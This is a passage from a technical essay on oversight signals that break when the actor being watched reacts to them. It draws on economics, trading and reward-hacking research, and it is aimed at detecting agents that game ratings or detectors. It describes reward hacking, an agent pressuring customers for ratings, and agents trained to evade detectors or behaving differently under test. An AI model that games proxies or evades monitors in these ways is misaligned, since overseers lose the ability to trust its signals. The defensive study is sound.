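They then applied both kinds of test to American data from 1960 to 2005. The Chow tests found no change in the equations for output, inflation or interest rates. A corrected test found a change in all three, with estimated dates between 1980 and 1983. This result counters the claim that the data show no instability, but it does not prove that monetary policy caused the change, since much else happened to the American economy in those years. Lubik and Surico acknowledge that their results depend on their model. On balance, the simulations are strong evidence that many earlier tests could not have detected the effect, while the American data are weaker evidence that it occurred.

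### Modest changes and large ones

Another possibility is that people respond to policy changes only when the changes are big enough to notice. In 2003, Eric Leeper and Tao Zha called a policy intervention "modest" if it does not noticeably alter what people believe about the policy regime. Analysts can predict the effects of a modest intervention from the old relationship. Lubik and Surico mention this as one possible reason even their corrected test seldom found a change in the output equation.

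Economists still rely on this idea. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) assume that people go on expecting the old policy even though the central bank surprises them in every period. They consider this sensible for modest interventions over short horizons. But the best interest rate path they calculated for the United States in 2006 and 2007 required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which they concede makes the assumption less credible. In *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, Wang (2026) writes that the assumption is least credible when deviations are large, persistent and all in the same direction, because people may then conclude that the policy regime has changed.

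This affects how far an overseer can trust the random nudges described earlier. The nudges are small, brief and equally likely to go up or down, so customers will probably not notice them, and they give a good estimate of b for customers who are used to the current agent. An update that makes the agent plead in every conversation is large, persistent and one-sided, so customers may start to respond differently. Two extra units of pressing would add a full point to the rating if b stayed at 0.5, but only 0.4 if customers tired of the pleas and b fell to 0.2.

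A change that is hard to detect is not necessarily modest in Leeper and Zha's sense, because the overseer may have too little data to see it.

### Treating each update as a regime change

A new model version, an edited prompt or a different objective can abruptly change an agent's policy. A company may update its agent every month, while economists have only a handful of policy changes to study over half a century. An overseer should treat each update as a regime change and test whether the old relationship between signal and target still holds.

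For the support agent, this requires some measurement of satisfaction that does not come from the ratings, such as a survey that the agent cannot influence. The overseer regresses satisfaction on ratings separately before and after the update, and calculates

W = (slope₁ − slope₂)² / (SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE is the standard error of each slope. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. This is the simplest form of the corrected test that Lubik and Surico used on the American data. Because each period has its own standard error, the test does not assume that the two are equally noisy.

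If an agent pressed at random before the update and reacts to its ratings afterward, the slope rises from 0.8 to 1.2. With perfect measurements of satisfaction, the overseer needs 26 weeks of data on each side of the update for an 80% chance of detecting this change. If the survey's errors vary as much as satisfaction does, the overseer needs about 150 weeks. A smaller update, which raises k from 1 to 1.2, changes the slope only from 1.2 to 1.28. Even with perfect measurements, detecting it would take about 940 weeks, or 18 years, on each side.

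Weekly averages are therefore too few to detect anything but a large change. If the agent works for fifty client companies, each with its own copy and its own ratings, the overseer can collect 940 company-weeks in about 19 weeks, provided the companies are independent. It also helps to give the new version to a random half of the companies while the others keep the old one. Otherwise the overseer might mistake a busy season for an effect of the update.

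The overseer should compare the levels as well as the slopes. Suppose an agent that presses at random starts to press one unit harder in every conversation. The slope of satisfaction on ratings stays at 0.8, but every rating is half a point higher, so a given rating implies 0.4 units less satisfaction than before.

Some agents change without an official update. A provider may replace the underlying model without notice, or an agent with a memory may gradually adopt a new habit. The overseer then has to search for the date of the change, as Castle and colleagues do, which somewhat reduces the test's statistical power.

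### Proxies that work only under the old policy

Machine-learning researchers have described the same problem. They call the signal a *proxy reward* and the target, which is what the designers want, the *true reward*. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under familiar behaviour, which the paper calls the *base policy*. The proxy needs only a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

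One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed means shorter journeys. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, but drivers stuck behind the blocking cars waited indefinitely. By total journey time, the result was about 25 times worse than normal driving.

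Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their environments, which also included insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a language model trained on a learned score of human preferences. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward. The language model's "true" reward was itself a larger learned score, which the researchers found could also be hacked with enough optimisation. That case therefore shows a proxy diverging from a better proxy rather than from what people want.

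They also derive a limit on how far a new policy can depart from the old one before the proxy stops giving any assurance. Let g be the gain in the proxy and G the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

G ≥ [g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the old one's, and is zero if they are the same. If the old policy divided its time equally among many situations and actions, and the new one divides its time equally among only a sixth of them, χ² is 5. With a correlation of 0.89 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, a χ² of 5 is just enough to reduce the guaranteed gain to zero. The true reward may still have risen, but the higher proxy score is no longer proof of it. If the new policy does something the old one never did, there is no guarantee, however high the correlation.

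When the researchers penalised departures from the base policy during training, the best versions improved on its true reward in all five environments, but the results depended on which kind of departure they penalised. In the insulin simulation, a policy could choose only slightly lower doses than the base policy in any given situation and still drive the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range, because the small differences added up. An overseer who compares two versions of an agent by giving both the same prompts could miss this kind of problem. It is safer to let each version run for a while and compare the situations they end up in.

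The benchmark in *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tests the critique on *world models*, neural networks that predict an environment's next state from its current state and an action. Xu trained the networks on simulated economies and tested them under new conditions, including changed policy rules. They predicted well under the training conditions, but their errors were up to about 40 times as large after extreme shocks. Changed rules caused large errors mainly when they moved the economy into unfamiliar states. In those cases, training the same networks on data simulated under other rules reduced the errors by a factor of 10 to 280.

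Xu attributes the failure to the network learning how the economy responds to an action only in combination with the rule that chooses the action. A network that learned the response separately could substitute the new rule and predict correctly. Similarly, in the ratings example, an overseer who knows that b = 0.5 and k = 1 can calculate the new slope when k changes, but one who knows only that the slope is 1.2 cannot. Xu adds that the substitution fails for variables that depend on what people expect of future policy, which is Lucas's original point.

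Extra training data did help, but the improvement may be hard to reproduce outside a simulation. Xu's training and test data came from the same economic models, so the extra data were guaranteed to be correct. An overseer seldom has a correct simulator of customers. The nearest practical substitute is to run the agent under several deliberately different policies and record what happens under each, as control engineers do when they change a controller's gain.

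### When the agent adapts to the detector

The overseer's monitoring is a policy, and agents may adapt to it much as Lucas's households adapt to taxes. Traders respond to the measures that others use to watch them, and some language models behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent can adapt to a detector without understanding it. If its developers penalise every flagged conversation, training will favour the kinds of pressing that the detector misses, the risk METR warned about.

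Suppose the support agent presses in 10% of its conversations. A detector flags 80% of those and, by mistake, 5% of the rest, so it flags 12.5% of all conversations. The overseer can recover the true rate with a simple correction:

share that press = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%

After further training, the agent presses just as often, but half of its pleas use wording that the detector flags no more often than ordinary conversation. The share of flagged conversations falls to 8.75%, and the same formula gives 5%. The overseer would conclude that pressing had halved when it had not changed. The formula fails because it still assumes the 80% detection rate, which depended on the agent's earlier wording.

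Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection, since an agent trained on its verdicts can learn to avoid being flagged without seeing how the detector works. It is better to keep at least one detector out of training. The overseer should also re-estimate the detection rate after each update by having people read a random sample of conversations that includes many the detector did not flag.

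## What liquidity measures teach about signals that actors can move

Stock traders adapted to other people's measurements long before AI agents did. *Liquidity* is the ease with which people can trade an asset without moving its price. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate *liquidity measures* from prices and orders. They also use these measures to look for traders with private information, because theory predicts that such traders make a market less liquid. Disclosure forms and court cases sometimes reveal later who traded on private information and when, so researchers can check what the measures showed on those days.

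### Four measures and what they assume

*Market makers* are dealers who offer to buy a share at one price, the bid, and sell it at a slightly higher one, the ask. The gap is the *bid-ask spread*. With a bid of $19.99 and an ask of $20.01, the midpoint is $20 and the quoted spread is 0.10%. Trades can also happen between the quotes, so researchers often prefer the *effective spread*, which is twice the distance from the midpoint to the trade price. If someone buys at $20.01 and the midpoint has risen to $20.006 five minutes later, the effective spread of 0.10% divides into a *price impact* of 0.06% and a *realized spread* of 0.04%, which the market maker keeps.

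Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. In the standard models, they widen the spread to cover these losses, so a wide spread is a sign of informed trading. This assumes that informed traders are in a hurry and accept the quoted price. A patient trader can instead post a *limit order*, an offer to buy at a chosen price that waits until a seller accepts it.

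*Kyle's lambda*, named after the economist Albert Kyle, measures how far prices move in response to *order flow*, the excess of purchases over sales:

change in price = λ × order flow + noise

In Kyle's model, one insider trades alongside uninformed traders, whose orders have a constant variance, and market makers see only the total. The more the insider knows relative to the variance of uninformed trading, the larger λ is, meaning that each order moves the price more. To estimate λ, researchers need to know whether each trade was started by the buyer or the seller. They usually assume that the side in a hurry got the worse price, so they count a trade as a purchase if its price was above the midpoint between the bid and ask quotes, and as a sale if it was below.

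*Amihud's ratio*, introduced by Yakov Amihud in 2002, is the size of a stock's daily return, ignoring the sign, divided by that day's dollar volume of trading. It needs only daily data. The ratio includes all of the day's price movement, whether or not trading caused it, so news that moves the price makes the stock look less liquid.

*PIN* is the estimated probability that an order comes from an informed trader:

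PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

Here α is the probability that private news arrives on a given day, μ is the number of orders informed traders send on such a day, and ε is the number of uninformed purchases per day, which equals the number of uninformed sales. If α is 0.4 and both μ and ε are 50, PIN is 20/120, or 0.17. Researchers cannot see which orders are informed, so they infer α and μ from days when purchases far exceed sales or sales far exceed purchases. PIN therefore assumes that informed traders reveal themselves by trading on one side of the market, and that uninformed traders are no more numerous on the days when informed traders choose to trade.

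### How an agent's own trades flatter a measure

Suppose a stock moves by 1% on a day when people trade $10 million of it, so its Amihud ratio is 0.10% per $1 million. If a trading agent had added $5 million of volume and 0.2 percentage points of movement, the ratio would have been

(1% + 0.2%) / ($10m + $5m) = 0.08% per $1m

The stock looks a fifth more liquid, although trading has become no cheaper for anyone else. The ratio falls whenever the agent's trades move the price less per dollar than the current ratio, here 0.04% against 0.10% per $1 million. This condition is easy to meet because news usually causes much of a day's price movement. If the agent buys while the price is falling, its trades shrink the day's movement to 0.8%, and the ratio drops to 0.053% per $1 million. Lou and Shu (2016) point out in *Price Impact or Trading Volume* that the ratio's construction ties it closely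 to trading volume.

An agent that sizes its orders by this ratio would place larger ones the next day. It could try to correct the ratio by subtracting its own volume, but the result, 1.2% / $10m or 0.12% per $1m, is too high because the movement still includes the agent's 0.2 points. To remove those, the agent would have to know how the price would have moved without its trades. That requires knowing its price impact, which the ratio was supposed to estimate.

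### Activist investors who choose their days

In the 2000s, American law required an investor who acquired more than 5% of a company's shares and wanted to influence its management to file a Schedule 13D form within ten days. The form listed the date, price and size of every trade the investor had made in the company's shares during the previous 60 days. In *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) used these lists to check what the standard liquidity measures showed on days these activist investors were buying.

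The activists' knowledge of their own plans was valuable. Fos reports that the shares beat the market by about 6% between ten days before the filing and the day after it. According to slides for a related paper, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices*, the average activist held 7.7% of the company at filing and had bought about half of that in the preceding 60 days. The purchases took place on about 15 days and made up around a quarter of all trading in the stock on those days. Informed trading should show up in liquidity measures in this case, if it ever does.

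The 2016 version of the slides, by Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2016), compares days with and without activist trades:

| | Activist traded | Activist did not trade |
|---|---|---|
| Return above the market | 0.64% | −0.04% |
| Share of the company's stock traded | 1.91% | 0.77% |
| Kyle's lambda (× 10⁶) | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| Price impact | 0.60% | 0.64% |
| Effective spread | 1.45% | 1.55% |

Prices rose on the days when activists bought, yet all three liquidity measures in the table indicated less informed trading than usual. The differences are statistically significant, but only the 29% drop in Kyle's lambda is large. PIN averaged 0.44 in the 60 days before filing, compared with 0.49 in a similar period a year earlier. In the 2012 slides, Amihud's ratio was 46% lower on activists' trading days, but turnover had more than doubled, which by itself lowers the ratio because volume is its denominator.

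The activists' own orders account for only part of the extra volume. Removing a quarter of the 1.91% leaves about 1.4%, still nearly twice the usual turnover. Either activists picked days when many others were trading, or their buying drew others in. Collin-Dufresne and Fos list both possibilities and have direct evidence for the first, because volume and returns in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, helped to forecast when activists would trade. Activists bought more when the market was busy and falling. An investor accumulating shares in one company has little effect on trading in the whole index, so this part of the pattern almost certainly reflects the activists' choice of when to trade.

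An investor's timing can make buying appear to narrow the spread when it actually widens it. Suppose half of all days are busy, with a spread of 1.2%, and half are thin, with a spread of 1.6%. An investor buys on half of all days, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the spread on those days. If the investor picks days at random, the spread averages 1.5% on buying days and 1.4% on the others, as theory predicts. If four fifths of the buying days are busy, the spread averages 1.38% on buying days and 1.52% on the others.

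The spread in this example is not corrupted, because it responds to the investor in the right direction. It fails as a detector because the investor acts when the spread is low for other reasons. Someone who recorded which days were busy could recover the 0.1 points by comparing busy days with other busy days, but they would need to know what the investor was waiting for.

Collin-Dufresne and Fos also built a model of this behaviour by letting the amount of uninformed trading vary in Kyle's. Let σ be the current variability of uninformed trading, v the share's true value, P its price and c a constant. If changes in σ are unpredictable, then

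λ = c / σ

insider's rate of buying = (σ / c) × (v − P) / time left

When uninformed trading doubles, the insider buys twice as fast and λ halves. These changes cancel, so the insider pushes the price up at the same rate as before, (v − P) / time left. λ is therefore lowest when the insider is most active. Uninformed traders also lose twice as much, even though λ has halved, because in the model their losses accumulate at the rate λσ², and σ, the amount of uninformed trading, has doubled.

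The second explanation is that activists use limit orders. Suppose an activist offers to buy at the bid of $19.99 and a hurried seller accepts. The trade happens below the midpoint, so the usual rule counts the activist's purchase as a sale. If the price then rises, it seems to have risen after a sale, which lowers the estimate of λ. In a subset of trades that Collin-Dufresne and Fos could match to market records, the rule often counted activists' purchases as sales.

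Fos notes that activists used limit orders most before they crossed the 5% threshold. After crossing it, they had ten days to file, and they traded on 57% of days, up from 35%. This is a first hint that liquidity measures might work better on traders who are short of time.

### Insiders who run out of time

Ahern (2018), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, tested that idea on illegal insider trading. His records come from cases that American authorities filed between 2009 and 2013. They cover 410 events, about half of them mergers or acquisitions, at 312 companies. The legal documents give the date of the original leak and the days on which insiders traded. Ahern followed each stock from 120 days to two days before the public announcement. Insiders traded on 4.6% of the resulting stock-days, which numbered about 48,000.

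Over the last 40 days before an announcement, the daily share of favourable events with insider trading rose from about 5% to around 30%. Volume climbed and prices rose by about 8%, but the liquidity measures stayed flat or fell slightly. When Ahern controlled for differences between events and for the usual pattern as an announcement approaches, almost none of the measures was related to insider trading.

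The picture changed when he took urgency into account. An insider who learns of a merger two months ahead can wait for a busy day, but one who learns of it on Tuesday and expects the news on Thursday cannot. Ahern defined urgency as one divided by the number of days left and estimated

insider trading = β × illiquidity + ψ × (illiquidity × urgency) + controls

where a positive ψ means that illiquidity becomes a better sign of insider trading as time runs out. For the quoted spread, β was negative and ψ positive. With no urgency, a spread one standard deviation wider went with a 0.6-point lower chance of insider trading that day. With urgency one standard deviation higher, it went with a 0.6-point higher chance. Ahern's figures imply that the sign changes roughly 30 trading days before the announcement.

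He describes the 1.2-point swing as 26% of the average likelihood. This fairly measures how much urgency matters, but half of the swing only cancels the negative relationship. A stricter definition of urgency, based on the time from the original leak to the announcement, reduced the swing to 0.7 points.

Short lead times are not randomly assigned either. Urgent events more often involved earnings news, larger companies and hedge fund managers, so the measures might work better for those events for some reason other than haste. Ahern's results did not change when he controlled for company size and type of event, which makes such a reason less likely but doesn't rule it out.

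He also had to consider how the authorities had found their cases. FINRA, an American financial regulator, runs a program called SONAR that searches market data for suspicious trades. If SONAR uses liquidity measures, the known cases will include too many that the measures could detect. Suppose a measure detects 20 of 100 episodes, investigators find all 20, and tips lead them to 8 of the other 80. The measure then appears to detect 20 of 28 episodes, or 71%, when its true rate is 20%.

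Ahern compared cases that FINRA had helped investigate with cases it had not, cases with and without FBI involvement, and large networks of insiders with small ones. Spreads and price impact were related to FINRA's involvement, which suggests that they had partly measured the chance of being caught. The only two measures that passed all the tests were *absolute order imbalance*, which is the difference between purchases and sales as a share of all trades, and how often a trade follows another in the same direction. In the later journal version, the measures that passed were order imbalance and the effective spread.

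The two versions differ on one of the measures that survived, which suggests the ranking is fragile. Kyle's lambda is another reason for caution, because only two of Ahern's eight ways of calculating it were significant under the stricter definition of urgency. Order imbalance has the best evidence, since it survived in both versions. But in both versions, none of the standard measures reliably detects insiders who have plenty of time.

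In *Chasing Private Information*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019) studied similar data, more than 5,000 insider trades in shares and options, and reached a bleaker conclusion. On days with informed trading, spreads were on average 10% lower in the stock market and 20% lower in the options market, while volume and volatility were abnormally high. They too found that traders picked days with a lot of uninformed volume. To check whether their results were explained by how cases were discovered, they looked separately at evidence from an official whistleblower reward programme and at FINRA's involvement.

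The studies agree that volume rises when informed people trade and that these traders choose which days to trade. They disagree about whether liquidity measures move in the wrong direction or do not respond. Ahern attributes the difference to his controls for the usual pattern before an announcement, which Kacperczyk and Pagnotta did not include. The contrast with Collin-Dufresne and Fos may also reflect a real difference, because activists decide when their information becomes public and most insiders do not.

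Competition can also keep informed traders from waiting. *Informed Trading before Unscheduled Corporate Events*, by Baruch, Panayides and Venkataraman, compares them to players in a prisoners' dilemma. All would get better prices with limit orders, but each risks losing the trade to a rival, so they use market orders, which execute at once. If they are unsure enough that rivals exist, they use limit orders instead. A measure that assumes informed traders hurry may therefore detect several competing insiders but miss one trading alone.

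An actor who avoids one measure may still leave traces in another. Collin-Dufresne, Fos and Muravyev, in *Informed trading and option prices*, found that the volatility implied by option prices fell on days when activists bought shares. But actors may learn about the second measure too. Ahern suggests that sophisticated insiders avoid options because option trades make them easier to convict, and the evidence in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2023), *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, fits a model in which insiders weigh the likelihood of prosecution as well as their effect on prices.

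### Orders that nobody could cancel

Timing also distorts estimates of what trading costs. Obizhaeva (2012), in *Liquidity Estimates and Selection Bias*, gives the example of a trader who wants 100,000 shares at a price of $40. After buying 80,000 at an average of $40.20, the trader sees the price jump to $45 and cancels the rest. The database records 80,000 shares at a cost of 0.5%. The missing 20,000 would have cost at least 12.5%, so the whole order would have cost

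0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 12.5% = 2.9%

which is nearly six times the recorded figure. Cancellation is common. Obizhaeva cites a 2005 study by Joel Hasbrouck and Gideon Saar in which only 13% of limit orders that could not execute immediately were ever filled. The bias can also go the other way, because people who trade on short-term news buy just as the price is about to rise anyway, which makes their trades look more expensive than they were.

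To avoid both problems, Obizhaeva looked for orders that no trader had timed or could abandon. When an investor such as a pension fund replaces one investment manager with another, it often hires a specialist to sell the old portfolio and buy the new one. The specialist gets the list of orders the night before and must complete them all, whatever prices do. The date usually depends on when an investment committee meets. Obizhaeva used about 2,680 of these *portfolio transitions* that took place between 2001 and 2005, with more than 400,000 orders. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016) later called such transitions natural experiments.

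For a stock whose price typically moves by 2% a day, she estimated

cost in hundredths of a percent = 0.30 × (order as % of daily volume) + 19.20

An order for a tenth of a day's volume would therefore cost about 0.22%. Measuring such a cost takes a large sample because price movements are much larger. If a trade costs 0.2% and the stock moves by 2% a day, you need about 780 independent orders for an 80% chance of distinguishing the cost from zero.

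Obizhaeva's estimates resemble those from before 2001, when American trading cost more. She concludes that the earlier studies probably made trading look too cheap because they left out cancelled orders. This is plausible but indirect, since the studies cover different years and use different methods. She also argues that Amihud's ratio implicitly assumes the same number of orders a day in every stock, and so overstates liquidity in busy ones. In her data, trading 1% of daily volume had about ten times as much price impact in the busiest stocks as in the quietest.

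Even these orders are not completely exogenous. On the New York Stock Exchange, the fixed part of the cost was 0.22% for purchases but only 0.09% for sales. Obizhaeva attributes the difference to the newly hired managers, who chose the shares to buy and may have chosen well, whereas the shares for sale came from managers who had just lost the contract. The dates of the trades were unrelated to prices, but the choice of what to buy may not have been, so the sales are probably the better guide to the cost of trading itself.

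### Agreement with a benchmark

Researchers more often validate a liquidity measure by comparing it with a more detailed one. In *Do liquidity measures measure liquidity?*, Goyenko, Holden and Trzcinka (2009) tested which measures based on daily data could stand in for measures based on individual trades. They compared monthly and annual estimates from the daily data with the effective spread, the realized spread and price impact. Some new measures of effective and realized spreads performed best.

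This is useful for studying decades or countries without detailed data, and it is a sound test of typical trading costs. But all the benchmarks come from trades that took place, so cancelled orders are missing from them too. The effective spread, one of the benchmarks, was lower on the days when activists bought, so a daily measure could match it perfectly and still fail to detect their buying.

The same measure can thus be a good guide to average trading costs but a poor guide to whether an informed buyer is in the market today. Errors in the average come from thousands of traders with different plans and may largely cancel. An informed buyer chooses when to trade, so the errors in detecting that buyer all fall on the days when the buyer is trading. Similarly, a high correlation between ratings and satisfaction across ordinary weeks is little evidence that ratings track satisfaction in the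 weeks when an AI agent would choose to press its customers.

### Testing a signal on known episodes

The traders in these studies were people and investment firms, so applying the results to AI trading agents is an inference. The inference is reasonable because an agent allowed to spread an order over several days can also choose when and how to trade. An agent trained to keep its trading costs low could learn to wait for busy days without intending to hide.

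The method carries over to other signals more directly than the numbers do:

1. Collect episodes in which records that do not depend on the signal show what the agent did and when.
2. Compare the signal during those episodes with the signal at similar times without them.
3. Do this separately for episodes in which the agent chose its moment and those in which it had no choice.
4. Check whether the result depends on how the episodes came to light.

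Suppose the support agent's overseer wants to know whether unusually high ratings reveal pressing. Transcripts are the independent record, and reviewers can read a random sample to find the conversations in which the agent pressed. If they read only the conversations with suspicious ratings, they will repeat the problem with SONAR and conclude that ratings are an excellent detector. They should also note whether the customer was already annoyed, because when the agent presses annoyed customers, pressing can seem to lower ratings, as it did in the agent's log.

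To get episodes in which the agent doesn't choose the moment to act, the overseer can copy the portfolio transition. The night before, someone randomly selects places in the queue, and the agent must plead for five stars in each of those conversations. It cannot skip belligerent customers, as some models did when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told them to share a rating link. If a detector catches 80% of these assigned pleas but only 40% of those the agent makes unprompted, about 23 episodes of each kind give an 80% chance of finding the difference.

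A gap like that could have two causes, just as activists had two ways of escaping notice. The agent may choose moments when pleas are hard to spot, or its own pleas may be subtler than the ones it makes on instruction. To tell which, the overseer can have the agent repeat its own earlier wording in the assigned conversations. If the detector again catches 80%, the agent's timing is the more likely cause, and if it catches only 40%, the wording is more likely.

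## Measuring how strong the loop is

An overseer who finds that a signal responds to the agent will next want to know how much the loop matters. *Loop strength* is how much further signal movement one unit of signal movement causes by way of the agent. In the ratings example, a one-point rise makes the agent press k units less, which lowers the rating by bk points. The loop strength L is therefore −bk, or −0.5 for b = 0.5 and k = 1. The half-point fall makes the agent press harder again, which restores a quarter of a point, and so on. If L is between −1 and 1, an outside movement of one point ends up as

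1 + L + L² + L³ + … = 1 / (1 − L)

For L = −0.5 this is 0.67, so the overseer sees only two thirds of a drop in satisfaction. An agent that pressed harder when its ratings rose (k = −1) would have a loop strength of 0.5, which would double every outside movement.

The overseer can measure L by adding a random amount to the rating that the agent reads, while recording the true rating. In the example, each added point lowers the true rating by a third of a point. In general, each added point changes the true rating by r = L / (1 − L), so L = r / (1 + r), which gives −0.5 again in the example. If the overseer can't alter what the agent reads, the only evidence may be a record of when things happened.

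### Events that trigger other events

Many signals consist of separate events, such as trades or alarms. A *Hawkes process*, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971, is a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected number of events per unit of time is

rate(t) = μ + sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all past events i

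Here μ is the *background rate* at which events arrive from outside. The *kernel* φ describes how much an event at time tᵢ raises the rate afterwards. The area under φ is the *branching ratio* n, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly.

Suppose an agent restarts a server whenever an alarm goes off, and the restarts sometimes set off other alarms. If each alarm leads to 0.7 more on average, those lead to 0.49, and those to 0.34. The total number of triggered alarms per outside alarm is

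n + n² + n³ + … = n / (1 − n) = 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3

Of the 3.3 alarms in this family, 2.3 come from the loop, which is 70%. The share always equals n, because

[n / (1 − n)] / [1 + n / (1 − n)] = n

This requires a constant background rate and an n below 1. When n is close to 1, small differences in it have large effects. One outside event leads, on average, to 9 more when n is 0.9 and 19 more when n is 0.95. At n = 1, which physicists call the *critical* point, the average family is infinitely large.

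To estimate n, researchers usually choose a shape for the kernel and find the values of μ, n and the reaction speed that make the recorded times most probable. They don't have to know which event triggered which. But the method infers feedback from how events cluster, and events can cluster for other reasons. The kernel also can't be negative, so the model doesn't describe loops that dampen outside movements, like the support agent's.

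### How much of a market's movement comes from itself

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, used the branching ratio to measure the reflexivity that Soros had described. They studied 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010 in E-mini futures, heavily traded contracts on the S&P 500 index. They counted changes in the midpoint between the bid and ask quotes, because trade prices jump between the two even when neither quote has moved. They fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes, which they considered short enough to treat the background rate as constant.

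The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. By this measure, outside information caused 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% after 2007. Filimonov and Sornette linked the rise to algorithmic trading. Busier markets alone did not explain it, because the ratio stayed low when the researchers randomized the times of price changes within each day.

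They also compared two sharp falls in 2010. On 27 April, after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, n did not change significantly. On 6 May, the day of the "flash crash", a large order set off a burst of algorithmic trading, and n rose from 0.72 to 0.95. Prices fell and volume jumped by similar amounts on both days, so n distinguished them where simpler measures did not. But these are only two episodes, and the researchers already knew what had happened in each.

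A short window misses slow feedback because it cannot contain both an event and one it triggers an hour later. Filimonov and Sornette acknowledged that their estimates were probably too low for this reason. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) fitted two-month periods of the same market with a kernel that fades much more slowly. They found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011.

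They then showed how Filimonov and Sornette's method could have produced a false rise in n. They simulated markets in which n was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years, as they had in the real data. When they applied the method to 30-minute windows of these simulations, n appeared to be below 1 and rising. The total feedback had not changed, but as reactions sped up, more of it fell within each window.

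This explains the rise well, but it doesn't establish that n is really 1. In a reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) simulated events that had no feedback but whose background rate changed from time to time. The fitted n was close to 1.

A simple formula makes it easy to see why. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, estimate n by counting the events in many windows of equal length:

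n ≈ 1 − √(mean of the counts / variance of the counts)

If events are independent and arrive at a constant rate, the variance equals the mean and n is zero. Triggered events come in bursts, which increases the variance, but so does a changing background rate. Suppose independent alarms average 50 per window on quiet days and 150 on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The mean is 100 and the variance is 100 + 50² = 2,600, so the formula gives n ≈ 0.80 even though the true value is zero.

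Researchers can correct for regular patterns, as Hardiman and colleagues did for the time of day, but irregular changes are harder to remove. The *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) estimates the changing background together with the feedback. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette warn that trends, shocks and shifts often look like long memory when analysts do not treat them properly (*The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, 2019). Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette found that n depends little on the length of the window, contrary to reports that it approaches 1 as windows get longer (*Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, 2021).

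A flexible background can cause the opposite error by absorbing slow feedback. According to *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026), once a model is detailed enough, slow feedback and background can be substituted for each other with almost no effect on the fit. The record then contains too little information to separate them.

The estimate of n also depends on the choice of kernel. In *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*, Lallouache and Challet (2014) fitted eight versions of the kernel to the same hours of euro-dollar trading and got average values of n from 0.41 to 0.77. The lowest value came from a single exponential, which Filimonov and Sornette had used in 2012 and which fitted these trades badly. The best version, with two exponentials, gave 0.64. Some kernels passed the researchers' statistical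 tests for an hour or a day of trading, but none passed for two days in a row.

Errors in recorded times also distort the estimate. Exchanges sometimes give several messages the same timestamp. If an analyst spreads them out at random within the millisecond, the resulting cluster can look like very fast feedback. In a test on data with known event times, *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) found that merging price changes less than a millisecond apart lowered the estimated feedback within one second by 2% to 7%. The estimate of total feedback was 5% to 20% too low in three of the stocks, mainly because the method counted slow feedback as background.

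The two camps agree that feedback over short periods increased between 1998 and 2010. The kernels that fit reasonably well mostly give values of n between 0.6 and 1, so a large part of the activity in these markets probably comes from the loop. The exact share is much less certain, and researchers still disagree about whether n is close to 1. Hardiman and Bouchaud add that their conclusion depends on treating the market as a Hawkes process, and that its real dynamics may be more complicated.

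An overseer should state the period an estimate covers, such as feedback within ten minutes, and use the same kernel and definition of an event when comparing two versions of an agent. It also helps to simulate alarms with the same busy and quiet periods but no feedback. If the method gives 0.5 for the simulated alarms, 0.6 for the real ones is weak evidence of a loop.

### When repeated retraining settles down

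A model that changes the data on which its developers retrain it is also part of a loop. In performative prediction, the data distribution D(θ) that a model with parameters θ produces is *ε-sensitive* if

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount data points must move to turn one into the other. A large ε means a small change in the model can change the data a lot.

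Suppose a video would get 3,000 views a day if the site predicted none, and each 1,000 predicted views add 700 because the site promotes videos it expects to be popular. If the model predicts 3,000 views, the video gets 5,100. After retraining, the model predicts 5,100 and the video gets 6,570. With more retraining, the predictions settle at 10,000, which matches the actual views, although 70% of those views exist only because of the prediction. This is the same share as in a Hawkes process with n = 0.7. If each 1,000 predicted views added 1,100, the predictions would grow without limit.

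Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ < γ

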